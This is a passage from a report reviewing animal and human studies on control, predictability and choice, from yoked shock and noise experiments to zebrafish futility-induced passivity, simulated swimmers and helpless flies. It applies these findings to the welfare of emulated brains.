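Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with shocks and loud noise, but an operator would mostly decide ordinary things for an emulated brain, such as when the lights come on, when food arrives and whether a door opens. Zoos, laboratories and nursing homes already make such decisions for animals and people who cannot easily leave. Researchers have studied whether letting them make some of these decisions themselves helps, but the effect of control is hard to isolate because control usually comes with other changes. A zoo that opens a second enclosure to its bears gives them more choice about where to go, but also more space, more variety and somewhere to hide.

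### Control, choice, predictability and challenge

Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define choice as selecting from more than one alternative, and challenge as an opportunity to reach a goal through skill and focused attention. They define control as the ability to predictably produce desired results. This is narrower than a nonzero contingency between action and outcome, because the subject must also want the result and be able to predict it.

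Predictability can have the same form as contingency, with a signal in place of the action:

predictability = P(outcome, given the signal) − P(outcome, without the signal)

Suppose a loud noise starts five times an hour at random. In any given minute there is about an 8% chance of it starting, so the listener can never relax. Now suppose a lamp lights up a minute before each noise and at no other time. The noise always follows the lamp and never comes without it, so the predictability is 1 − 0 = 1. The listener hears just as much noise and still cannot stop it, but while the lamp is dark they know that no noise is about to start.

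| What the subject has | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A monkey can move between two cages but cannot leave either | Control over being caged |
| Predictability | A tone sounds before every shock, and nothing stops the shock | Control, choice and challenge |
| Control | One switch turns off a noise that starts at random times | Predictability of the start, and any challenge |
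| A task that demands effort and attention | Students sort cards against the clock while the experimenter secretly decides whether they succeed | Control over the result |

These concepts overlap somewhat. The monkey in the first row controls which cage it is in, and anyone with a working switch can choose between noise and quiet. Welfare scientists usually use "choice" more narrowly, to mean selecting among several things the animal might want. The last row only looks like a challenge, because success in a real challenge depends on skill, which is a form of control.

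Control over when something starts also makes it predictable. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever can predict the food from its own press. A yoked rat gets the same food at the same moments but cannot predict when it will arrive. The two rats therefore differ in predictability as well as control, unless the yoked rat gets a signal before each delivery.

### Agency in animal welfare science

Animal welfare scientists usually call what these conditions support agency. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, define it as the capacity of individual animals to engage in voluntary, self-generated, goal-directed behaviour that they are motivated to perform. They assess whether an animal has opportunities to exercise agency by looking for choice, control and challenge.

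Littlewood and colleagues explain the place of agency in the Five Domains Model, a widely used scheme for assessing welfare, and apply the model to captive sugar gliders and racing greyhounds. Assessors gather evidence on nutrition, the physical environment, health and behaviour, then use it to cautiously infer the fifth domain, the animal's mental state. The behaviour domain, called "Behavioral Interactions" since the 2020 version, covers the animal's opportunities to exercise agency. Assessors using the model therefore consider an animal's control even when nothing unpleasant is happening, though control counts because of the experiences it is thought to produce.

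In *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, Špinka (2019) distinguishes four levels of agency. A passive or reactive animal does nothing or only responds to events. An action-driven animal pursues something it wants now, such as food. A competence-building animal explores, plays or learns in ways that will be useful later. An animal with aspirational agency plans for long-term goals in light of its own past. Špinka thinks aspirational agency is much less prominent in other animals than in people.

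Low agency is not always a bad sign. A polar bear mother does best by lying still in her snow den for weeks, while a pygmy shrew must eat at least once an hour to survive a European winter. Špinka holds that passivity and reactivity are the best response to events that an animal can neither influence nor predict, which fits the revised theory of helplessness. No single amount of activity can therefore be the standard for every species, and an emulation would inherit the needs of the animal it copies.

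Špinka lists three ways agency can improve welfare. Acting on the world can be pleasant in itself, it can build skills for coping with later difficulties, and it may help an animal develop its full natural potential. On pleasure, he draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described a "seeking" system in the mammalian brain that makes exploration rewarding. The rat experiments on immunization give some support to the idea that agency builds coping skills, but only for control over shock, not over food or light.

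Definitions of agency also differ in ways that affect what a keeper would have to provide. Englund and Cronin define agency as successful engagement with the environment beyond the satisfaction of immediate needs, whereas Špinka counts looking for the next meal as agency. A cage with a food lever would therefore provide agency under Špinka's definition but might not under Englund and Cronin's.

Recommendations to give captive animals control came before much of the evidence. In a doctoral thesis on marmoset monkeys, Badihi (2006) wrote that many guidelines called for complexity, choice and control, although quantitative evidence that these improve welfare was lacking. Experiments that test this vary considerably in how well they separate the effects of control from those of other factors.

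### A warning is worth something too

Jay Weiss, whose rats had fewer ulcers when they could control shock, also tested shocks that rats could predict but not control. In *Somatic effects of predictable and unpredictable shock* (1970), rats that heard a tone before each shock developed much less stomach ulceration than rats that received the same shocks without warning. A common explanation is that when a warning is reliable, its absence signals safety, as the dark lamp does in the example above, so the animal need not stay afraid all the time.

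Weiss (1971) then varied control and warning together in *Effects of coping behavior in different warning signal conditions on stress pathology in rats*. In each trio of the triadic design, one rat could turn a wheel to avoid or escape shock. Some trios had a warning signal, some had a clock-like series of signals, and some had no signal. Control and warning had separate effects. Warning signals reduced ulceration in both the rats with control and the yoked rats, and the rats with control had milder ulcers than their yoked partners with or without a warning.

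In a companion experiment, Weiss gave rats a brief shock each time they made the response that avoided or escaped the main shock. These rats developed worse ulcers than their yoked partners. They were punished for using their control, much as the students would have been disqualified for taking off their headphones. Weiss proposed that ulceration depends on how often an animal tries to cope and on whether its attempts produce clear signs of safety. Control that works but punishes its user may therefore be worse than no control.

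### The same noise, food or light without the lever

Yoked comparisons also offer the clearest test of control outside the shock box.

Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976), in *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, used the triadic design with 24 rhesus monkeys, half a year old and half three years old. The noise was a recording of power tools, heavy machinery and pneumatic drills, played at 100 decibels in four 13-minute periods with two minutes of quiet between them. The monkeys with control had learned to stop the noise by pressing a lever. The experimenters drew blood immediately afterwards and compared its level of cortisol, a stress hormone, with the level in a sample taken 24 hours earlier.

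Cortisol did not differ significantly between the monkeys with control and monkeys that heard no noise, but it was clearly higher in the monkeys without control. In a later stage the experimenters gave the group with control a lever that no longer worked, and their cortisol rose to the level of the monkeys that had never had control. This change between stages had a large effect, accounting for nearly half of the relevant variation in cortisol (a partial eta squared of 0.47, calculated from the reported test). With only eight animals per group, however, differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. Dufour (1977), in *Recent Literature on the Non-Auditory Effects of Noise*, a collection compiled for the US Environmental Protection Agency, rated the experiment fairly well controlled.

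In the monkey noise experiment, the lever appeared only at the end of each 13-minute period of noise, and trained monkeys pressed it within a few seconds. They could not make the noise any shorter than 13 minutes, so they gained almost no quiet by pressing. This rules out less noise as an explanation, which several of the experiments with people could not do. But the lever also signaled that the noise was about to end, and monkeys without control got no such signal. In the later stage, a lever that did nothing appeared at irregular times, so the monkeys lost the signal along with the control. Either control or the signal could explain the cortisol results.

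These results conflict with the stress hormone findings in male rats but agree with those from the ten volunteers who heard equally loud noise. Primates may differ from rats, or shock may raise these hormones so strongly that control cannot bring them down.

#### Growing up with a lever

Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973), in *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats*, raised rats in cages where pressing levers produced food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats lived in matching cages and received the same food, water and lighting changes but could not control them, and a third group grew up in ordinary laboratory cages. When the experimenters later put the rats in an unfamiliar open space, those that had had control moved about more and defecated less, which researchers take as signs of lower fear.

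Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, studied 20 infant rhesus monkeys living in five groups of four. In two groups, the "masters", the infants could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. In the yoked groups the devices did nothing, and the infants received a reward whenever a master earned one. The masters later showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored more. Drewsen (1985), in *Auditory stimulation and control as sources of environmental enrichment*, citing an earlier presentation of this work, reports that caretakers and observers who did not know the design found the masters friendlier.

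The number of animals makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Infants in the same group play together, frighten each other and calm each other down, so their behaviour is not independent. A bold infant in one master group, for example, could have made its companions bolder too. The comparison between master and yoked monkeys is therefore closer to a comparison of a few groups than of many individuals.

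The cortisol results are again mixed. In *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) gave 12 infant monkeys food treats for 12 weeks. Some earned the treats by pressing a lever, and the others received them on a schedule yoked to the first group's. The monkeys with control pressed more, but their baseline cortisol was no different. In the noise experiment, Hanson and colleagues measured cortisol straight after an unpleasant event, and control may affect cortisol only then.

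#### Light for marmosets and music for macaques

Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012), in *The psychology of control*, gave 12 pairs of marmosets control over an extra light in their cages, which also gave off heat. Each of another 12 pairs was yoked to one of these and got the same extra light whenever that pair switched theirs on. The light did the yoked animals some good, but control over it had a greater effect, judging by changes in how active the animals were (p < 0.01) and how often they scent-marked (p < 0.05). With 24 pairs, this is the largest of the yoked experiments on primates. The p-values don't measure how large the differences were.

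Yoking also isolates the effect of control less well for pleasant things than for shocks. A master pair of marmosets that feels cold can switch on the light and warm up. Its yoked partners get the light at the same moment, when they may already be warm, so they receive the same amount of light but less of it when they want it. Shocks don't raise this problem because no animal ever wants one. The advantage of control over light, food or treats may therefore come partly or wholly from better timing, which an attentive keeper could also provide.

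Control over something the animals do not care about seems to have little effect. Drewsen (1985) let a group of six adult macaques turn jazz piano on and off for two hours a day, four days a week, over nine weeks. Four yoked adults heard the same music from a speaker, and three others had a box with levers that did nothing. The monkeys with working levers played about 50 minutes of music per session but showed no clear benefit. Their friendly behaviour rose slightly, but so did their threats, and cortisol in their urine showed no consistent change. The yoked monkeys threatened each other less during the music weeks.

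Observers noticed that the yoked monkeys often shook their cages and flipped their heads when the music suddenly started. Drewsen suggested that the master group, unlike the yoked group, might have been able to predict the music, which is the same confound as in the noise experiment. The groups also differed in size, number of infants and housing.

In these shared cages, a monkey that never touched the lever had no more control than a yoked one, because it got food, light or music when a companion wanted them. One of two emulations sharing a virtual room could likewise lack control, and a rule that counts working switches would not detect this.

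| | Animals | What the master controlled | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 24 macaques | The end of loud noise | Cortisol no higher than without noise | A sign that the noise was ending |
| Joffe and colleagues | Rats | Food, water, lighting | Less fear in an open space | Timing and predictability |
| Mineka and colleagues | 20 infant macaques | Food, water, treats | Less fear, more exploring | Timing and predictability; few groups |
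| Buchanan-Smith and Badihi | 24 pairs of marmosets | Extra light and heat | Better activity and scent-marking | Timing and predictability |
| Drewsen | 13 macaques | Music | Little or no benefit | Group size and housing |

In all of these experiments, masters and yoked animals received the same things, so variety and total amount can't explain the differences between them. Hanson and colleagues also avoided the problem of timing, because relief from drills is welcome at any moment. But none of the experiments shows whether the masters benefited from control itself or from knowing what was coming. An experimenter could test this by giving yoked animals a short signal before each event, as Weiss did with shock.

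### Choosing for its own sake

Some experiments on choice solve the timing problem differently, by yoking an animal to itself. Englund and Cronin review two in which capuchin monkeys did computer tasks. In one, Beran and colleagues found that the monkeys did better when they chose the order of the tasks than when the computer assigned it, even if the assigned order matched the preferences they had already shown. In the other, Perdue and colleagues let the monkeys pick between an icon that allowed them to choose the order and an icon that left it to the computer. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer copied their earlier selections.

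A monkey in this position gets the order it likes either way, so better outcomes don't easily explain its preference for choosing. Choosing again could still help if the monkey's favorite order has changed, but the tasks are so similar that this seems unlikely to explain the whole preference. Beran's monkeys also preferred to choose even though they lived in enriched surroundings with plenty of other opportunities for choice.

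Animals will also work for food they could have for free. The Refinement Database, a catalogue of research on the treatment of laboratory animals, summarises an experiment by Neuringer (1969) in which pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets, even though the same food was freely available. Perhaps producing the food is itself rewarding. But an animal with long practice at the task may also carry on out of habit, so this result is weaker evidence for the claim than the capuchins' preference.

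Options can matter to animals even when they rarely use them. Englund and Cronin describe polar bears that paced less and played together more when their zoo opened their private dens, although the bears spent only 2% more of their time there. They infer that the bears benefited from having a choice rather than from the dens themselves. Another explanation is that the dens were valuable as a refuge the bears could use when needed. The study compared periods with and without access to the dens, so it cannot separate the effect of choice from the other effects of access.

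In a study of American mink, the time the animals spent with a resource was a poor guide to how much they valued it. They spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths when they had access to both, but they worked much harder to reach the baths. Their cortisol also rose when experimenters shut them out of the baths, but not when they lost the nest boxes. Keepers who judged by time spent would have removed the baths. An operator who could log every second of an emulated mink's day could easily make the same mistake.

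More options may not always be better. Englund and Cronin note that people sometimes choose badly when they have too many options, and that nobody knows whether other animals do too. They also point out that most of the research is on primates, which tend to live in complicated groups and eat varied diets, and may value choice more than reptiles or fish do.

### Plants, films and visitors

The best-known experiment on control in human care took place in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, expected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that this might be reversible. They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a different treatment to each. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they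 were responsible for themselves, and told those on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. Fourth-floor residents could choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film, while second-floor residents were given a plant that the nurses watered and told which night was theirs.

The experiment covered 91 residents, 47 on the fourth floor and 44 on the second. After three weeks, ratings showed improvement in 93% of the fourth-floor residents, while 71% of those on the second floor had become more debilitated. Rodin and Langer (1977) reported that eighteen months later, seven of the fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 on the second floor.

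These numbers made the study famous, but they are weak evidence about control. The experimenters assigned whole floors rather than individual residents, so anything that differed between the two floors, such as a good nurse or an outbreak of flu, could have produced the result. Even if residents had been assigned individually, chance would produce a gap in deaths as large as 15% against 30% nearly one time in ten. Many of the measures are also incomplete. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of happiness studies, lists data for 45 people and 51% non-response.

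The fourth-floor residents also received more than control. They got an encouraging speech, a living thing to care for and a reason to think the staff saw them as capable. The second-floor residents heard a speech that may have discouraged them, so part of the gap between the floors could reflect harm to that group. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports a study in which 14 residents received both a message about control and real opportunities to exercise it, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Both studies changed the message and the opportunities together, so neither can show which one helped.

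In a better-designed experiment, *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged* (1976), Richard Schulz randomly assigned about 40 individual residents of a retirement home to four groups. The first group decided how often a student visited them and for how long. The second knew in advance when the student would come and how long the visit would last, but did not choose either. The third received visits at unpredictable times, and the fourth had no visitor.

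Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and mood than those with random visits or none, but residents who only knew the schedule did just as well. Predictability accounted for all of the apparent benefit of control in this experiment. With roughly ten people in each condition, Schulz could have missed a modest extra benefit of control, but the result is a good reason to doubt that the yoked experiments with food and light had isolated the effect of control.

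### When control is taken away

The student visits in Schulz's experiment ended after about two months. Schulz and Hanusa traced the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later in *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978) and found no lasting benefit. The residents who had controlled the visits or known their schedule had gained most, but they declined sharply after the visits ended, while those with random visits or none stayed about the same.

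The reformulated theory of helplessness may explain why these residents fared worse than Langer and Rodin's. The fourth-floor residents heard that they were responsible for themselves, which is an internal and stable cause, and they kept their plants. Schulz's residents owed their improvement to a student's visits, an external cause that ended when the student left. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that this explanation is a guess. Schulz's residents also lost company when the students left, and they may have missed that more than control over when the visits happened.

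Hanson and colleagues saw harm from losing control more directly, because the noise stayed the same. When the lever stopped working, the monkeys' cortisol rose only as high as in monkeys that had never had control. Cortisol did not change in the other two groups over the same weeks, so the passage of time does not explain the rise. The three-year-olds that lost control also became more aggressive than those in any other condition. Monkeys that had never had control were not especially aggressive, though they had less social contact. Losing control therefore affected behaviour in a way that never having it did not.

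In an experiment by Stroebel (1969), which Drewsen describes, rhesus monkeys in restraining chairs used one lever to cool an overheated cage and to stop loud noise, annoying lights and mild shocks. When Stroebel took away the lever, he also ended the heat, noise, lights and shocks, yet the monkeys stopped grooming, made repetitive movements and performed poorly on lever problems. Drewsen took this as a sign that exercising control matters in itself. However, using the lever was probably the restrained monkeys' only activity, so boredom could explain the decline just as well.

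Keepers risk something similar when they improve an enclosure only temporarily. In *The effects of increased space, complexity and choice, together with their loss*, Badihi, Morris and Buchanan-Smith (2007) studied one family of marmosets that was given a larger, more complex enclosure and then lost it. They concluded that the loss might have harmed the animals' behaviour and social relations, but a study of one family cannot support a firmer conclusion. Englund and Cronin list the effects of removing choice among the open questions in welfare science, and they note that animals in human care are likely to lose choices they have been given.

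These findings seem to conflict with the protection that rats gained from earlier control, but the kinds of loss differed. The rats' wheel always worked, and they received the inescapable shocks in a different apparatus without a wheel. The monkeys' familiar lever stayed in front of them but stopped working, and Schulz's residents lost visits they had come to enjoy. To separate the effect of losing control from the effect of losing the visits, an experimenter would have to keep the visits coming at the rate the residents had chosen and take away only their control over when the visitor came.

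## Living animals in virtual worlds that stop responding

When Hanson and colleagues switched off the monkeys' lever, everything else in the cage still worked. An experimenter can switch off much more in virtual reality, where a computer generates the scene around the animal and updates it as the animal moves. Changing one setting can stop the scene from responding to any of the animal's movements, for a minute or throughout early life. An operator would have the same power over an emulation. Many virtual-reality experiments cause the animal no pain, so they can also show what a lack of control does without shock or loud noise.

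### Fish that swim and get nowhere

Zebrafish larvae tend to swim in the direction the scene around them moves. This keeps them in place in a stream, because when the current carries a larva backwards, the riverbed seems to slide forwards and the larva swims after it. Larvae are also transparent, so a microscope can record the activity of most of a larva's brain cells while it behaves.

Duque, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, held each larva's head in agarose, a stiff jelly, left its tail free and showed it a pattern of stripes. Each fish went through 10 to 15 trials. For the first minute of each trial, the stripes stood still. For the next minute they drifted forwards in a closed loop, so that swimming slowed and then reversed them, as if the fish had moved ahead. For the last two minutes,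 the open loop, they drifted forwards whatever the fish did. By the contingency definition, the fish controlled the stripes during the closed loop but not during the open loop.

When the open loop began, the larvae swam harder and sometimes struggled, making large, uncoordinated tail movements. Then they stopped swimming for tens of seconds before trying again. Neuroscientists call this pause futility-induced passivity.

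In another version of the experiment, the experimenters paralyse the fish and record the electrical signals that reach its tail, and software uses these signals to move the stripes. An emulation would need the same loop, with a model in place of the living brain. The larva can still discover that the loop is broken, because what it sees no longer matches its attempts to swim. The exact copy in the recorded room had no such mismatch to detect, since everything it saw matched its own actions.

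### The circuit behind giving up

Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues traced the circuit at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, and published their findings in 2019 as *Glia accumulate evidence that actions are futile and suppress unsuccessful behavior*. The circuit works as a cycle.

1. The larva swims, but the scene does not move as it normally would. A cluster of noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain fires. (American papers call noradrenaline norepinephrine.)
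2. The noradrenaline raises the level of calcium inside radial astrocytes, which are glial cells, meaning brain cells that are not neurons. With each failed swim the calcium builds up further.
3. When the calcium reaches a critical level, the astrocytes activate inhibitory neurons in the hindbrain, and these suppress swimming.
4. While the larva is still, no swims fail. The calcium drains away and the larva swims again.

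In a 2019 press release, Janelia said that normal fish rarely paused, while fish with overactive astrocytes spent over half their time "languishing in defeat". The experimenters showed that astrocytes can stop a fish from swimming, but they did not measure anything like a feeling of defeat. The title of their paper refers to unsuccessful behaviour rather than defeat.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) found in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* that the same noradrenaline neurons also cause the burst of effort before the larva stops. When they stimulated these neurons with light, the movement circuits became more active almost immediately, and a longer period of inhibition followed. The two phases depend on different receptors. A drug that blocks beta receptors made the burst much weaker. A drug that blocks alpha-1 receptors, through which noradrenaline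 raises calcium in the astrocytes, left the burst intact but reduced the passivity.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how the astrocytes affect the neurons. As their calcium rises, the astrocytes release ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP into adenosine, which acts on neurons to suppress swimming. Larvae given caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, spent less time passive in the open loop but were just as likely to struggle. To check that the ATP came from astrocytes and not neurons, the experimenters silenced the neurons with a drug and activated the astrocytes directly, and the ATP level still rose.

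A larva keeps swimming until its noradrenaline neurons detect failure, whereas a rat, on the revised theory of helplessness, becomes passive after prolonged shock unless its prefrontal cortex detects control. In this respect the larva resembles the dogs of the first theory, which supposedly became passive because they had learned that their actions were useless. But larvae swim normally in the next closed loop, so they do not carry over a lasting expectation that their actions are useless.

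### What ketamine and stress hormones do

In rats, a single dose of ketamine protected against the effects of inescapable shock a month later. Duque and colleagues briefly bathed larvae in ketamine and let the drug wash out. These larvae then spent less time passive in the open loop than untreated ones (15 fish against 16), and the effect was still present a day later. The treated larvae swam harder in the open loop than in the closed loop, so they could still tell that their swims were failing. A different anaesthetic had no effect on passivity, so slow recovery from anaesthesia is an unlikely explanation.

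Two days in hydrocortisone, a stress hormone, had the opposite effect, making larvae more passive in the open loop but not in the closed loop. Ketamine reversed this change.

Ketamine seems to work by overactivating the circuit. While the drug is present, the noradrenaline neurons become more active, and calcium in the astrocytes stays high for more than 20 minutes. After the drug has gone, both kinds of cell respond less to failed swims. Duque and colleagues produced the same change in behaviour without ketamine by stimulating the noradrenaline neurons with light for half an hour or by activating the astrocytes with a chemical.

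The researchers also looked for a similar process in mice, using a common test of antidepressants in which a mouse hung by its tail struggles and then goes still. In eight mice, calcium in the astrocytes of one region of the cortex rose during the struggle and peaked as the mice stopped moving. The timing matches that in fish, but the recordings alone cannot show that the astrocytes made the mice stop.

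These parallels make larvae useful for finding drugs, but they do not show that a passive larva is in a state like depression. A larva that perseveres after ketamine is not obviously better off, because it spends more energy on swims that achieve nothing. An operator could make an emulated larva persevere in the same way by making its astrocytes less sensitive to noradrenaline. It would look less discouraged but have no more control than before.

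### Giving up and helplessness

Duque and colleagues describe the larvae's giving up as analogous to learned helplessness. They acknowledge qualitative differences between the fish and mammal tests, and these differences are large.

| | Larvae in an open loop | Rats after inescapable shock |
|---|---|---|
| Painful event | None | Up to 100 shocks |
| When the animal is passive | While its actions are useless | Later, when its actions would work |
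| Where | In the same virtual scene | In a different apparatus |
| How long it lasts | Tens of seconds at a time | Usually two or three days |
| When control returns | It swims normally | It often fails to escape |
| Main cells involved | Noradrenaline neurons and astrocytes in the hindbrain | Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus |

The helpless dogs and rats sat through shocks that they could have stopped. A larva that stops swimming in an open loop misses no opportunity and saves energy, so its brief passivity is a reasonable response, as Špinka thinks passivity can be. The larva would be helpless in the sense of the shock experiments only if it stayed passive after the scene started responding again.

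Zebrafish can develop something closer to helplessness after shock. According to *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health*, larvae 10 to 15 days old become immobile when given inescapable shocks. As they do, the ventral habenula, part of a small region that influences the brain's serotonin and dopamine neurons, becomes unusually active. Duque and colleagues cite earlier work in which ketamine reduced this immobility by changing activity in the habenula and the raphe. They note that the circuit for futile swimming overlaps little with either region. Zebrafish therefore seem to have at least two routes to passivity, and the one that follows shock involves the raphe, as in rats.

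The two kinds of passivity are harder to separate when a larva tries and fails to escape something unpleasant. Chen and colleagues shone ultraviolet light, which larvae find unpleasant, on freely swimming larvae that could not get away from it. The larvae swam vigorously and then went passive. They went passive sooner if the experimenters had first given them a compound that releases ATP under ultraviolet light. ATP can therefore make larvae give up sooner during an unpleasant event as well as during a merely futile one.

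Drifting backwards may itself be unpleasant. Duque and colleagues describe both the open loop and tail suspension as aversive situations that the animal tries to leave. The drift does affect the larva's behaviour, since it swims to hold its position, but a reflex could produce that swimming without any feeling. Activity in the noradrenaline neurons does not settle the matter either. According to *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, these neurons also help the larva respond to a shortage of oxygen, and stimulating them for a minute affects swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. Activity in this circuit would therefore not show that an emulated larva was frustrated, or even that its swims were failing.

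An experimenter could test for true helplessness by adding a painful event to the virtual world. In *Zebrafish capable of generating future state prediction error show improved active avoidance*, fish in virtual reality learned to avoid a one-second shock. When their surroundings turned blue, they had ten seconds to swim to a virtual red region ahead, and when their surroundings turned red, they had to stay where they were for ten seconds. Adding yoked and unshocked groups would turn this into the triadic design. A later test in a different scene could then show whether virtual control protects against helplessness as control of a real wheel does.

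### A simulated fish that also gives up

An agent can reproduce the larvae's behaviour without any external reward or punishment. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, built a simulated swimmer with five joints, controlled by a neural network. In the first stage of training, the swimmer moved freely and one part of the network learned to predict how each movement changes the scene. The researchers then froze this predictor, fixed the swimmer's head so that its movements no longer changed the scene, and trained another predictor under the new conditions.

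When the swimmer moves, the two predictions disagree, because the scene would have shifted in the old world and does not shift in the new one. When it keeps still, the predictions nearly agree. Keller and colleagues call the size of the disagreement the mismatch. The swimmer's reward comes from changes in it:

reward = |running average of the mismatch − mismatch now| − cost of effort

Suppose the mismatch is 10 when the agent swims and 0 when it is still. After a long rest, the running average of the mismatch is close to 0, so the reward for swimming is about 10 before the effort penalty. If the agent keeps swimming until the average reaches 8, the reward for swimming falls to 2, while the reward for stopping is 8. The agent stops, the average slowly falls, and swimming becomes worthwhile again.

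The trained agent settled into a stable alternation between swimming and stillness. Agents trained with four other kinds of built-in curiosity ended up either always active or always passive. Keller and colleagues then compared the trained agent's network with real larvae by pairing each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity was most similar. The agent accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain, given the differences between larvae. Picking the best match from many units makes a high score easier to get, but an untrained network and the other kinds of agent scored lower under the same procedure.

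Keller and colleagues built much of this outcome into the training. They chose a reward that favours periodic switching, penalised effort to encourage the agent to try being passive, and rewarded it for resting in the first stage of training. The model therefore shows that a simple rule is enough to produce the behaviour, but larvae may use a different rule. The network also has no glial cells or noradrenaline, only units whose activity resembles theirs. In this report's terms, it is a simulation of a larva, not an emulation.

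The agent stops when its actions have no effect and later tries again, although its designers gave it nothing that stands for pain or distress. An operator should therefore treat brief passivity after futile effort as weak evidence that an emulated animal is suffering, and weaker still if the animal recovers as soon as its actions work again.

### Growing up without control over the view

The larvae lost control for two minutes at a time, but in 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein studied a much longer loss of control in kittens they raised in the dark. They put the kittens in a lighted carousel in pairs. One kitten could walk, and a linkage carried the other along an equivalent path in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The walking kittens later avoided a steep drop and put out their paws as a surface approached. The carried kittens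 did neither reliably until they had spent about two days moving freely in the light.

The kitten carousel is an early yoked experiment without shock. It also shows that a deficit from lack of control can stay hidden, because the carried kitten saw the same surroundings as its partner and had no task to fail until someone tested how it placed its paws.

Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller repeated the idea in virtual reality. *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex* (Attinger 2017) describes how they reared mice in the dark except for time in a virtual world. For one group, the scene moved as the mouse ran, while yoked mice saw scenes that moved independently of their own running.

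The researchers then looked at the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In a normal mouse, some neurons there respond when the scene suddenly stops while the mouse is still running. Medical Xpress' *Coupling of movement and vision* (2017) explains that inhibitory and excitatory neurons together compute the difference between the visual motion expected from the running speed and the actual motion. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (Widmer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the finding that mice raised without coupling between running and visual motion had no such responses until they first experienced normal coupling, so seeing alone was not enough to develop them.

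A mouse can already move its eyes, head and body when its eyes first open, so it takes some effort to separate seeing from controlling what it sees. In *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex*, 16 mice stayed in complete darkness until they were 40 days old. They then saw for the first time, and got normal control over what they saw in a later stage of the experiment. According to the paper, the visual cortex's responses changed significantly with each step.

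Some effects of early experience may last. Widmer and colleagues removed NMDA receptors from part of the visual cortex before the mice had seen anything. The neurons later responded less to mismatches, and the mice were worse at learning a task that required guiding their movements by sight. Adult mice could learn such a task without the receptors. The experiment is only indirect evidence about control, because it blocked the brain's ability to change and left the coupling between movement and vision normal. The mice and kittens that lacked only the coupling recovered at least some of what they were missing once they had it.

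A working loop can also be too simple. In most virtual corridors, mice can move only forwards or backwards, and each step always shifts the scene by the same amount. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* suggests that mice may overlearn this simplified link between running and seeing. The locus coeruleus, the mouse's main cluster of noradrenaline neurons, signals mismatches to the whole cortex and helps it adapt to them. Noradrenaline thus appears to signal in both mice and zebrafish that an action did not have its usual effect, but in the mouse experiments this leads to learning rather than giving up.

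These findings bear on welfare, even though none is about distress, because an animal that cannot guide its paws by sight has lost an ability it needs, whether or not it minds. That loss would matter most for an emulation that starts as an immature brain and develops inside its virtual world. A scan of an adult mouse would copy a visual cortex that months of ordinary movement had already shaped. A virtual world that did not respond to the mouse's movements could not have prevented that development, though it might still disrupt what the mouse sees and does from day to day.

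## Which emulated brains could be harmed by a lack of control

The first emulations will probably copy small animals, and they will be incomplete. Whether a lack of control could harm one of them depends on what a nervous system needs to show the helplessness effect, and on whether an animal that shows it also suffers. Fruit flies, which have tiny brains, show something like the effect, and so does part of a rat's spinal cord when it is disconnected from the brain.

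### Flies in a box

Yang, Bertolucci and colleagues (2013), in *Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness*, put single fruit flies in a small chamber that heated up whenever the fly stopped walking. These flies reliably started walking again to escape the heat. Other flies, heated regardless of what they did, stopped responding, walked slowly and rested for longer, and the change was greater in females than in males.

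Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, repeated the experiment with mild electric shocks and the full triadic design. A fly with control got a shock when it had rested for more than a second, and the shock ended when it walked. Its yoked partner, in a separate chamber, got the same shocks whatever it did. After 20 minutes the experimenters stopped the shocks and watched the flies for another ten. The 220 yoked flies walked less, walked more slowly and paused for longer than their partners, while the flies with control behaved like 174 flies that had received no shocks. In other tests, yoked flies took twice as long to leave a dark chamber for a lighted vial. They also failed at first to avoid the half of the chamber where they got shocks, but began to learn to in the second round of training.

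The yoked flies' walking returned to normal over a second 20-minute session in which they could stop the shocks, though the change took several minutes.

The design has a weakness that the dog experiments did not share. A fly with control gets shocks only when it has stopped, but its yoked partner also gets them while walking, so the partner may walk less because the shocks punished walking. Batsching and colleagues thought this very unlikely but could not rule it out. Heat and shock produced similar results, which they took as evidence that lack of control was the cause, but the heat experiment had the same weakness. Heat might also simply wear flies down. *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* (2020) offers some evidence against this, because the drop in yoked flies' activity did not depend on how much heat they received.

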